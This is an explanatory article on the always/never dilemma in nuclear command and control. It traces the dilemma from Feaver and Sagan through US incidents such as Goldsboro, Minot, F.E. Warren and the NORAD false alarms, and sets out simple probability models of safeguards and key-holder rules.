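# The always/never dilemma in weapons command and control

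## What the always/never dilemma says

The always/never dilemma is the conflict between two demands that political leaders make of weapons, especially nuclear weapons: that they always work when leaders properly order their use, and that they never work otherwise. The term comes from the study of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, rules, codes and communication links that a state uses to manage its nuclear weapons and, if it decides to, fire them. Every nuclear-armed state faces the dilemma, and each balances the two demands in its own way. Much of the scholarship relies on American cases because the American record is the most open.

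### The two demands

Peter Feaver, the political scientist who named the dilemma, states it precisely with Geers in a 2017 book chapter, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. They write that political authorities required that nuclear weapons "always be available for use, even under the most extreme conditions", such as the aftermath of a surprise attack. The authorities also required that nobody ever use the weapons by accident or without proper authorisation. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) says more briefly that weapons should always launch on orders and never without them.

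To meet the "always" requirement, the weapon must survive and detonate, someone with the right to order its use must survive, the order must reach a crew, and the crew must carry it out. *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux 2021) groups these conditions under reliability. It splits "never" into safety, meaning that no weapon detonates through mishandling or faulty design, and security, meaning that the people with custody of a weapon do not use it without permission from the political leadership. Neither "always" nor "never" covers whether the order is wise, so the system meets both requirements even if a president orders a strike because of a false warning and the crews obey.

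The two demands are logically consistent. Together they require that a weapon work if, and only if, someone with the right to do so orders its use. They conflict in practice because equipment and people have to distinguish proper orders from everything else by imperfect signs. Suppose that a bomb in a bunker near a frontier has a coded lock on its arming circuit, and that only officials in the capital have the code. A thief who carries off the bomb cannot arm it. But if the president orders the bomb's use and an enemy missile destroys the transmitter before the code goes out, the crew cannot arm it either, even though they are loyal and the order is genuine.

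Removing the lock would let the crew do its duty, but it would also let the thief set off the bomb. Keeping a card with the code in the crew's own safe would get around the broken transmitter, but it would mean trusting everyone who can open the safe. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Feaver (2017) said that measures that improve the always side can compromise the never side, and vice versa. Some safeguards, though, reduce readiness little or not at all. Feaver also told the senators that no single best balance exists, because the right one changes with technology and with the state's adversaries.

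### Why leaders make both demands

The always demand comes from deterrence, which tries to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation. The demand was weak at first. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history and critique of American launch authority, reports that the United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. Strategic Air Command, the Air Force organisation responsible for dropping them, expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, and in 1948 its commander said that a single bomber might take up to five days to take off. With no nuclear-armed rival, the country could tolerate such delays. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1957 Strategic Air Command had cut the time it needed to go to war to two hours.

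A threat to retaliate deters only if the attacker expects the means of retaliation to survive the attack. Feaver told the committee that adversaries would have a strong incentive to strike first and early in a crisis if a massive or clever first strike could make the arsenal unusable. The demand that weapons always work therefore extends to the aftermath of a surprise attack, the situation that the threat is supposed to prevent.

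Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, thought that a fairly large number of American or Soviet weapons would survive an attack, but that the organisations directing them probably would not. He estimated that 1 to 5 per cent of either arsenal would be enough to disable the other side's command system. Other analysts were less pessimistic. Paul Davis, who worked on nuclear forces at the Pentagon during the Cold War, recalls that, according to the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s, the United States would have retaliated massively after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps less coherently than planned. But Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, adds that the fear of paralysis never went away, and that it strengthened the argument for launching before the enemy's warheads landed.

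Davis believes that the United States could now wait many hours before answering a surprise nuclear attack. Cold War planning combined the always demand with the need to respond quickly, and his proposal separates them. The always demand doesn't itself include a deadline; the urgency comes from doubt about whether the weapons, or the people authorized to order their use, will survive.

The "never" demand comes from how destructive nuclear weapons are. Armies tolerate rifles that go off by accident and shells that fall short because the damage is local and the war goes on much as before. In Feaver's account, even one nuclear detonation would be grave in itself and might start an escalation that threatens civilisation. The tolerable failure rate is therefore tiny, and it has to hold across a whole stockpile for decades. Knight-Boyle puts the American stockpile at nearly 4,000 weapons. If each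 had a one-in-a-million chance per year of going off by accident (a figure chosen only for illustration), the stockpile would average one accidental detonation about every 250 years.

Both demands come from the weapons' destructive power, which makes the threat worth having and an accident intolerable. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control of the weapons, which can conflict with the other two.

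### Where the phrase comes from

Feaver set out the dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. He and Peter Stein had already published a history of permissive action links, the coded locks on American warheads, in 1987. Feaver's *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, published in *International Security* in the winter of 1992/93, extended the analysis to states that had recently acquired nuclear weapons or might soon do so. According to its abstract, reliable data on their command systems were scarce, so the article proposed a general deductive framework. This framework treats the dilemma as a claim about what any nuclear state must want, so analysts can use it to examine a new arsenal before its actual procedures are known.

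In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan (1993) credited the phrase to Feaver and put the dilemma more starkly. After studying accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces, he concluded that the military commands had been "asked to do the impossible". Political leaders wanted them to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, whether the United States struck first or had already suffered a catastrophic attack. The same leaders wanted the commands never to have a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use.

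Sagan defines "never" more broadly than Feaver does. A bomber that crashes and scatters plutonium without a nuclear explosion breaks Sagan's rule against serious accidents, even though nobody has used a weapon. His use of "impossible" also depends on taking "always" and "never" literally, with no exceptions. He judged the commands' actual record more generously. Although it was worse than the public knew, he thought it was better than anyone had a right to expect, and that the failures he found reflected the limits of organisations in general rather than incompetence.

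Weapons engineers also use the phrase. Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, used it as the title of a documentary. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, the announcement of the film, describes an "Always/Never paradigm" that still pervades the laboratory, and slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2018) list "Ensure Always/Never" as part of its role. These examples don't show whether Feaver took the phrase from engineers, because the film dates from 2010 and the slides from 2018, long after his book. The laboratory claims that the two aims are much older than the label and go back to the decision after the Second World War to rely on nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

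Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, reports that Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer whom the film-makers interviewed, objected to the film's picture of a balance between the two aims. In his view, command over the most destructive American forces has leaned "much more strongly toward always" for much of the period since the Cold War began.

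### Positive and negative control

Analysts call the measures that serve the "always" demand positive control and those that serve the "never" demand negative control. Positive control measures, such as spare radio links, airborne command posts and constant exercises, make sure that an authorised order gets through and that crews carry it out. Negative control measures prevent use without an authorised order. They include coded locks, message authentication and rules that require two people to act together. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* treats the balance between positive and negative control as a state's answer to Feaver's always/never dilemma.

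The balance can change. Steinbruner observed that the overriding aim in peacetime is to prevent the unauthorised use of even one weapon. If commanders kept the peacetime restrictions in a severe crisis, an enemy could defeat their forces by destroying the central leadership, so alert procedures shift the balance towards positive control. He doubted that central leaders could fully manage this shift, because the procedures are too complex and widely dispersed, and individual commanders have to respond to events around them.

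Steinbruner pointed out that "negative control" is a label used by outside observers and was not standard in the military. In official American texts, the word "positive" may refer to either side of the dilemma, depending on the context. For example, an American safety standard calls for "positive measures" to prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a nuclear weapon except at the direction of competent authority. In Steinbruner's terms, these measures, which include coded locks, are a form of negative control.

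### Authority to use and ability to use

Authority is the legal right to order a weapon's use, and ability is the physical means of using it. A person may have one without the other. A president cut off from every transmitter still has the authority but not the ability. Under some arrangements that Arceneaux describes, military operators have assembled weapons and working launchers at all times, so they have the ability to fire on any day but not the authority.

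Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, came across such a case in late 1960. By his later recollection, which Burr retells, he was visiting an airbase in West Germany where German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear bombs. Agnew asked the American soldier on guard what he would do if the pilots ran to their aircraft and took off without authorization. The soldier was unsure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. Little besides one sentry's rifle could have stopped the pilots from using weapons they had no authority to use.

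Before a war, a president can also authorise commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, which is called pre-delegation. This permission is of little use unless the commanders also have the means to act on it.

### From the president to the crew

In Knight-Boyle's account, the present American chain of command begins with the president, who alone may order nuclear use and needs nobody's consent. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase of about 40 pounds that holds a book of prepared strike options and communications equipment. To give an order, the president contacts a command centre, probably the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and proves his identity with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". This code does not unlock any weapons. The centre then converts the order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly only about 150 characters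 long, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the weapons. It can send the message within a minute, and airborne command posts can take over if the fixed centres are out of action. The crews take sealed cards from locked safes and compare the codes on them with those in the message. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer also fetch a key from another safe. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. On land, each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers. When both officers in a crew turn their keys together, it counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles, in as little as two minutes from receipt of the order. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

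If an attack is incoming, experts estimate that the president has less than ten minutes to decide whether to give the order before the ability to respond is at risk.

The authority to launch and the ability to do so are separated throughout this chain. The president has the right to order a launch but no means of carrying it out. The command centre supplies the unlocking codes but may not send them on its own initiative. The crews have the missiles and the keys but must wait for both the order and the codes. The two-vote rule for land-based missiles guards against unauthorised launch, because one crew cannot cast both votes, and still allows a valid order to be carried out if three of the five crews are lost or refuse.

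## Failure to fire, accident, unauthorised use and mistaken orders

The chain from the president to the crews can go wrong in four ways. A weapon may fail to fire after a proper order, which breaks the "always" demand. It may go off by accident, or someone may use it without authority, and either event breaks the "never" demand. Finally, every link may work as intended but carry out an order that the president gave because of a false warning. The United States has avoided all four with nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, attributes the absence of any accidental or unauthorised detonation to luck. In several incidents, some of the protections failed.

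### Failure to fire: F.E. Warren, October 2010

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman IIIs, one-ninth of the country's land-based missiles, for about 45 minutes. According to the Associated Press's *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*, investigators traced the fault to a replacement circuit card that sat an eighth of an inch short of its proper position in a computer slot.

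The launch centres send each missile regular electronic queries about its condition. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the queries fell out of step and jammed one another, like 50 people talking at once on the same radio channel. The crews isolated the problem and moved control of all 50 missiles to a single centre. The squadron's five centres are meant to back one another up, but this fault disrupted all five at once.

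Nobody ordered a launch during those 45 minutes, so the incident doesn't prove that the missiles would have failed to fire. The spokesman said their wartime capability "was never affected". *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports the official view that an airborne launch centre would have taken over in a real emergency. That backup would have been most reliable in a crisis that built up slowly, because in a surprise attack it would have helped only if the aircraft was already flying or could take off in time.

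The fault also weakened negative control. *Out of Control* (2010), an early account from Arms Control Wonk, reports that some of the missile system's built-in security measures failed along with the launch links. The Air Force sent security forces to physically inspect all 50 sites, which Cronk reports took several hours. A properly seated card would have served both the "always" and the "never" requirements. Investigators had seen the same problem in 1998, but the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations made then, including laying a straightedge across the cards after replacing any of them.

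### Accident: Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 4 megatons. The plane was carrying complete weapons because Strategic Air Command kept part of its force armed and ready at all times.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a 1987 Sandia review's reconstruction of what happened to the bomb that came closer to exploding. A pin kept the bomb's generator from starting, and the crew could pull the pin from the cockpit with a cord. As the aircraft came apart, the weapons bay twisted and pulled the pin out. When the bomb fell free, a cable came away and the generator began to supply power. From then on the bomb behaved much as it would have over a target. Pressure switches closed as it descended, its parachute opened, a timer ran and its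 batteries came on. When it hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

One more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe", so the bomb did not explode. Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) reports that Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that this "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. In a film Sandia made for its own staff, engineers say that switches of this type had operated inadvertently in 30-odd other incidents.

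The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped earlier. According to the 1987 review, its conventional explosive detonated on impact. The government never recovered one part, which contained enriched uranium, and instead obtained the right to stop anyone from digging there. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the impact also turned this bomb's safety switch to "armed" but broke the switch's contacts. A crash could therefore move the same kind of switch that had prevented a nuclear explosion.

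The Goldsboro accident violated Scott Sagan's version of the "never" demand, which rules out serious weapon accidents, but not Feaver's narrower version, because neither bomb produced a nuclear explosion. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan, which was a complete "never" failure with a much less destructive weapon.

### Unauthorised use and loss of custody: Minot, August 2007

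No one is known to have used a nuclear weapon without authority, so the evidence consists of weaknesses that an insider could have exploited. William Stevens, a former Sandia official whose history of weapon safety was published by the National Security Archive, describes one in the Polaris A-3 submarine missile. A knowledgeable crew member could have launched the missile by tampering with the metal shields around its launch circuits. The Navy's first proposed remedy did not satisfy civilian officials, and the Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars changing equipment and procedures. Stevens also worried that the training manuals were thorough enough to teach a malicious reader how the weapons worked, and he recommended giving the manuals to fewer people.

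On 30 August 2007 the Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were supposed to load a B-52 with two pylons, each holding six cruise missiles without nuclear warheads, for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel that advises the Pentagon, traces the error to a late change of plan. Maintenance staff decided to send a different pylon in place of one of the two because its missiles had parts nearer their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily work documents, so the crews took a pylon whose missiles still had their warheads.

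Four groups should have caught the mistake. The crew that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly, and the towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew skipped their checks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the flight crew inspected only one pylon, the one with the inert missiles. The aircraft then stood at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

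The Defense Science Board found that these habits had developed over years. Crews had begun to hook up the trailer before the first check was finished, to save time. Minot had once marked inert missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, though it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles.

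The Air Force disputed that it had lost custody. In *Air Force releases B-52 munitions transfer investigation results*, Randolph quotes Major General Richard Newton as saying that the weapons "never left the custody of Airmen" and were never unsecured, but the National Security Archive says that they sat unguarded for hours. Airmen had physical possession of the missiles throughout, but for most of that time they didn't know that the missiles carried nuclear warheads. This falls short of unauthorised use, which would also have required someone with the intention and the means to set one off. But negative control depends on knowing where every weapon is, and the Air Force did not know this for several hours.

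### Mistaken orders: the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analysed data from warning satellites and radars, and officers there said they had no sign of an attack. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared but later showed land-based Soviet missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre then received its own warning of submarine missiles.

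*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, explains the cause of the false alarm. NORAD tested its communication lines by continually sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would appear. A faulty chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. This reproduced the alarm, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

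The command posts rejected the warning within minutes. Their direct feeds from the satellites and radars showed nothing, the supposed attack followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. But the alert procedure was still running, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked more convincing. According to the National Security Archive, screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, and after eight minutes NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists says instead that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes because satellites had not confirmed any missiles. By then missile crews had gone to their highest alert, bomber crews had boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post had taken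 off without him.

Hart and Goldwater say that someone inadvertently put simulated attack data into NORAD's live computer system. Davis disputes the common story that an airman loaded the wrong training tape, and blames a software fault that apparently nobody could reproduce.

Accounts also disagree about when Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. call about an attack. Davis and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* place it in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980 and says the computers showed 2,200 missiles. The June date fits better, because the display at Strategic Air Command had lit up about half an hour before the call, and a chip that turned zeros into 2s could easily have produced the number 2,200.

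Neither alarm led to a launch order. American officers had three levels of conference for assessing a warning. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 first-level conferences about possible threats to North America, as well as 3,703 routine ones. They held four at the second level, which brought in senior commanders, and two of these dealt with the alarms of 9 November and 3 June. Nobody had ever convened the third level, which would have included the president.

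### Whether "never" should cover mistaken orders

If Carter had launched missiles in response to one of these alarms, he would have broken neither demand, because neither covers whether an order is wise. The launch would have been an authorised mistake, meaning a properly ordered use of a weapon based on a false belief.

*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) sets out four possible outcomes of a warning. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

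| | President launches at once | President does not launch |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is real | Retaliation | Failure to respond |
| Attack is not real | Authorised mistake | Close call |

Winnefeld calls it a disaster either to fail to respond to a real attack or to launch on a false warning. Yet the weapons and crews could meet both the "always" and "never" requirements in all four cases. "Always" applies only once an order has been given, so a president who hesitates during a real attack does not violate it.

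One reason to extend "never" to mistaken orders is that an authorised launch ordered by mistake would do as much damage as an unauthorised launch of the same missiles. Readiness makes such mistakes more likely, because a plan to launch before enemy warheads land leaves only minutes to judge a warning. If "never" excludes these mistakes, the dilemma understates the risks of readiness.

*Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford 2010) supports the wider version. It separates the risk of deliberate nuclear use from that of inadvertent use, and discusses launches on false alarms alongside accidents. Davis wants American planners to put more emphasis on avoiding "ill-informed or unwise employment" as well as accidents. In his model, a decision to retaliate must be well informed and rational as well as legitimate. He thinks most work on command and control has concentrated on carrying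 out whatever the president decides.

One reason to keep these problems separate is that they need different remedies. A coded lock or a two-person rule can stop someone who has no valid order, but not a mistaken order from someone with the authority to give it, because the codes are valid. To prevent a mistaken order, a state needs better warning, more time, or another official's consent. If crews had to confirm that an attack was real before they obeyed, they would gain a veto over the president, and a genuine order might not be carried out.

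"Unwise" is also much harder to test than "unauthorised", because investigators can establish whether a bomb went off without an order, but people may never agree on whether a retaliation was wise. A narrower change would avoid this difficulty by extending "never" only to launches based on a factual error, such as a belief that missiles were coming when none were. Even then, meeting the demand would depend on both how well the weapons and crews obey and how accurately leaders understand events. It is clearer to keep the usual definition of "never" and count authorised mistakes as a separate risk of readiness.

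The warning system has a similar conflict. Hart and Goldwater note that its satellites have to be sensitive enough to detect every missile launch, but that other sources of heat can look like one. Making the detectors less sensitive would reduce false alarms but increase the chance of missing a real attack.

### Winnefeld's delayed response

Winnefeld proposes another option for the president, called "decide under attack". The president would order retaliation while the warning was still uncertain, but the forces would wait a few hours before carrying it out. If the warning turned out to be false, the command system would still be intact, and the president could cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the surviving forces would carry out the order. A president who survived could change the response based on new information.

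The president could still launch immediately if there was no doubt about the attack. Winnefeld wants adversaries to know about the delayed option so they don't expect to escape retaliation by killing the president or creating confusion. He distinguishes this option from the automated "Dead Hand" system that Russia reportedly has, because a president would still have to give the original order.

The proposal lowers the risk of an authorised mistake, but once the first order is given, forces will launch unless they receive a cancellation. Winnefeld accepts that disaster could follow if a false warning and a launch order coincided with the loss of the whole command system, or with the president being incapacitated and no successor available. He considers this extremely unlikely. Having observed many exercises, he thinks a president is far more likely to be uncertain during the few minutes there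 are to decide.

His four outcomes leave out a real attack that the president blames on the wrong country. A delay would give officials time to discover the error, but if the attack destroyed the leadership, the forces would strike the wrong target.

The main objection is that the retaliatory forces may not survive the wait. Winnefeld himself expects a first strike to destroy most of the land-based missiles. He would keep them for immediate launch and as insurance against technical faults elsewhere. Bombers are rarely on alert, and he says that neither their survival nor their communications are guaranteed. Retaliation would therefore depend mostly on submarines, and the order would have to reach them before the attack destroyed the transmitters. During the Cold War, Steinbruner worried that weapons might outlast the organisations directing them. The same worry applies here, although sending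 the order in advance partly addresses it.

Ford would strengthen the command system first. He argues for missile defences and for warning and communication systems that can survive an attack, so that leaders can absorb one before they respond. He thought in 2010 that this might give the United States a credible option to ride out an attack for the first time in decades. The delay is safe only if the forces and communications needed for a response survive it. If an adversary thought it could destroy them during those hours, the policy would weaken deterrence.

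### What near misses show about probability

None of the American incidents ended in a launch or a nuclear explosion, and analysts disagree about what that means. A near miss may show that the safeguards work, or that a disaster will happen once luck runs out. Ford calls this difficulty "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase borrowed from Sagan. Sagan's study of the American forces emphasised the hidden dangers.

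People can read the same incident as evidence that the safeguards worked or that they nearly failed. In the Sandia film about Goldsboro, one engineer says some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed, while others could say that all but one switch had operated. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had corrected the computer's mistake and the "total system worked properly". Auditors at GAO, Congress's audit agency, told a House committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". They put the price of the faulty chip at 46 cents and the cost of fixing it and the related testing problems at more than $16 million.

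Decades without an accidental nuclear detonation are weak evidence that the risk is very small. If the chance of one, *p*, is the same every year and each year is independent, the probability of 80 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.7 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence, 80 safe years rule out only annual risks above roughly one in 27. A review in the late 1960s set a much stricter American standard, an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. Confirming that from experience alone would take about three million years without a detonation.

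A Sandia review found that experts could not predict how likely some weapons were to detonate in a severe accident. Senior officials nevertheless decided in the 1970s that, since no accidental detonation had occurred, they could order more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. Experts at Sandia found this attitude disturbing.

Estimating the missing probability from near misses also requires information about all the occasions when nothing went wrong. The 30-odd unintended operations of the Goldsboro type of switch would be alarming if they came from 300 flights, but much less so if they came from 300,000. Incidents also lead to fixes, so the old failure rate may no longer apply. After June 1980, NORAD stopped sending test messages that looked like real warnings. But at F.E. Warren, the Air Force had failed to act on some of the lessons of 1998, and the fault recurred.

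Near misses can reveal whether safeguards fail together. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation "negligible", partly because a weapon had four separate control mechanisms. If, as an illustration, each failed in one accident out of 100 and the failures were independent, all four would fail in one accident out of 100 million. But if the accident itself defeated three of them, all four would fail in one accident out of 100. At Goldsboro the breakup and fall of one aircraft set off almost the whole arming sequence. At Minot four groups missed the warheads, probably in part because they all believed that the missiles were inert.

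The June 1980 incident is stronger evidence than Goldsboro that the safeguards worked, because the command posts had separate feeds from the satellites and radars that the faulty chip could not affect. But it happened in peacetime, and the attack that the false data showed made little sense. Hart and Goldwater noted confusion in the command posts even after the officers had rejected the data, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with false signals.

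## When safeguards cost readiness, and when they do not

Independent data helped the command posts reject the false warning of June 1980. Independence also largely determines how much a safeguard reduces readiness, as a small model shows.

### A model of key-holders

Suppose a weapon fires when its keyholders turn their keys. Each keyholder obeys a valid order with probability 0.99. When there is no valid order but something tempts or misleads the keyholders, such as a forged message, each turns the key with probability 0.01. The keyholders act independently. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real launch crews.

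Suppose each holder fails to carry out a valid order 1 per cent of the time and acts wrongly 1 per cent of the time. If the weapon has two holders and both must turn their keys, it fires on a valid order with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent, so it fails to fire 1.99 per cent of the time. Wrongful use requires both holders to act wrongly, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. If either holder can fire the weapon alone, it fails to fire only 0.01 per cent of the time, but the probability of wrongful use is 1.99 per cent.

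With a third holder, the rule can instead be that any two of the three can fire the weapon. The weapon then fails to fire only if at least two holders fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. The same calculation applies to wrongful use.

| Who must turn a key | Failure to fire | Wrongful use |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
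| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.001% |

With only two holders, the designer has to choose which demand to favour. With three, the weapon does more than 30 times better on both demands than with one, although wrongful use is still slightly more likely than when both of two holders must agree. Five holders, any three of whom can fire the weapon, do better on both demands than any smaller group. The two demands therefore trade off when resources are fixed, but a state that pays for more people, keys and communication links can meet both better.

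Under the two-vote rule for American land-based missiles, both members of a crew must act to cast a vote, and votes from any two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch. Given the model's figures, a squadron would fail to fire less than once in a million valid orders and would fire wrongly about once in ten million tests of its discipline.

These results depend on the holders failing independently. Suppose that in one case out of 1,000, the same false warning reaches every holder and they all fire without waiting for an order. Under the two-of-three rule, wrongful use rises from 0.03 to 0.13 per cent, and adding holders cannot bring it below 0.1 per cent. A shared cause can also defeat the "always" demand. At F.E. Warren, one badly seated circuit card disrupted all five launch centres.

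Launch officers also share training, supervisors and habits. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* reports that in 2014 the Air Force found 34 missile officers cheating on their monthly certification exams, and that it had decertified 92 by the end of its investigations. None of them misused a weapon. But officers who copy one another's answers may have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a second officer is less likely to notice the first one's mistake.

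### The two-person rule

The two-person rule applies the "both of two" arrangement to everyday work with nuclear weapons. Blair (2015), a former launch officer's rebuttal to the Air Force, describes it as requiring two qualified people to watch each other whenever they are near the weapons or their controls. The rule is older than electronic locks. According to Crawford (2023), the main protection in the early years was a hardened building with a bank-vault door, where the military stored the bombs' nuclear cores. Few people had access, and mechanical locks enforced the two-person rule.

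How much the two-person rule reduces readiness depends on where it applies. In peacetime, a missing person at a storage vault delays maintenance, but a launch officer who refuses to turn a key prevents that crew from casting its launch vote, even when the order is valid. The rule also works better against a lone thief or saboteur than against a mistaken assumption. At Minot, several people handled the missiles without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads.

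### Safety devices that stopped warheads from working

The arithmetic for key-holders also applies to electrical parts. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) explains that in the 1940s the United States had only enough fissile material for a few weapons, so designers wanted each one to work. They aimed for no more than two duds in 100,000 uses. Yet some of their components were ordinary products with high failure rates, including clock timers from household ovens. The designers duplicated parts so that the bomb would still work if one of a pair failed. They also gave each electric detonator two of the fine wires that set it off.

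Arming switches stand in a row between the power supply and the detonators, and every one has to close before the bomb can explode. An extra switch makes an accidental explosion less likely, but it also gives the bomb another way to fail. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Sandia engineer Weaver calls this the "Always/Never" problem. In the late 1950s, Sandia wanted to fit missile warheads with switches that would close only when they sensed the conditions of flight, such as acceleration. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable.

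A committee of weapons experts had already relaxed the "always" requirement for a single warhead in the early 1950s, as fissile material became more plentiful, from two duds in 100,000 to one in 100. This left room for safety devices, because a switch that fails once in 10,000 uses adds little to a permitted failure rate of one in 100. Planners can also compensate for a possible dud by assigning a second weapon to an important target, but they have no remedy for an accidental nuclear explosion.

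The W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, shows how a safety device can reduce readiness far more than this. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) gives the account of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed the warhead. The designers wanted it to be "one-point safe", meaning that it would produce no significant nuclear yield if its conventional explosive went off at a single point, as might happen in a crash. They had not achieved this when the United States suspended nuclear tests in 1958, and they could not develop a safer design without tests. So they added a mechanical device that kept the warhead safe until it was armed.

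The safety device in the W47 warhead corroded. In many of the warheads inspectors sampled, it would not complete its arming movement, which indicated that a large fraction of all W47s would be duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. Firing a second missile at the same target would have helped less than usual, because its warhead could have had the same fault.

After testing resumed, Livermore replaced the warhead's first stage with one that was one-point safe by design. The new version met the safety requirement without the device and its corroding part. With testing suspended, the designers could make the warhead safe only by making it less reliable, but once they could test again, they could improve both safety and reliability.

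Miller and colleagues argued that the United States needed to keep testing, so they had a reason to pick cases where tests mattered. But the W47 was their own laboratory's failure, which makes their account of the fault more credible.

They report a similar problem with the W52, an Army missile warhead designed at Los Alamos. In 1959 two accidental explosions there killed six people, and the laboratory switched to a less sensitive explosive. It could not test the new version during the suspension, but was confident enough in its calculations to put the warhead into service untested in April 1962. When Los Alamos finally tested it, the W52 produced only a fraction of its expected yield, too little to be militarily acceptable. The laboratory successfully tested a new design within three months.

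*Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a critique by the campaign group Los Alamos Study Group, claims that safety upgrades will reduce reliability because designers can no longer test new warheads. The W52 supports this, but the claim is less convincing for changes that leave the explosive and nuclear parts alone. Miller and colleagues say that engineers modernising the B61 bomb needed a nuclear test to certify a safer explosive, but added all the other modern features without one.

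### The 1968 criteria

The core of early nuclear bombs was kept outside the weapon. This made an accidental nuclear explosion practically impossible, but crews had to insert the core before using the weapon. In the late 1950s the laboratories moved to sealed weapons with the nuclear material already inside. These were quicker to use, but they lost the protection of keeping the core separate.

Weaver cites an early military study that shows how much the risk depended on readiness. It estimated a one in 10 million chance that a given weapon would explode accidentally over its lifetime if it stayed in storage. For weapons loaded on aircraft, the estimates were one accidental explosion of an atomic bomb every decade and a one-in-five chance of one involving a hydrogen bomb. These figures are rough guides at best, because the storage and aircraft estimates do not measure quite the same thing and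 the study drew on few accidents.

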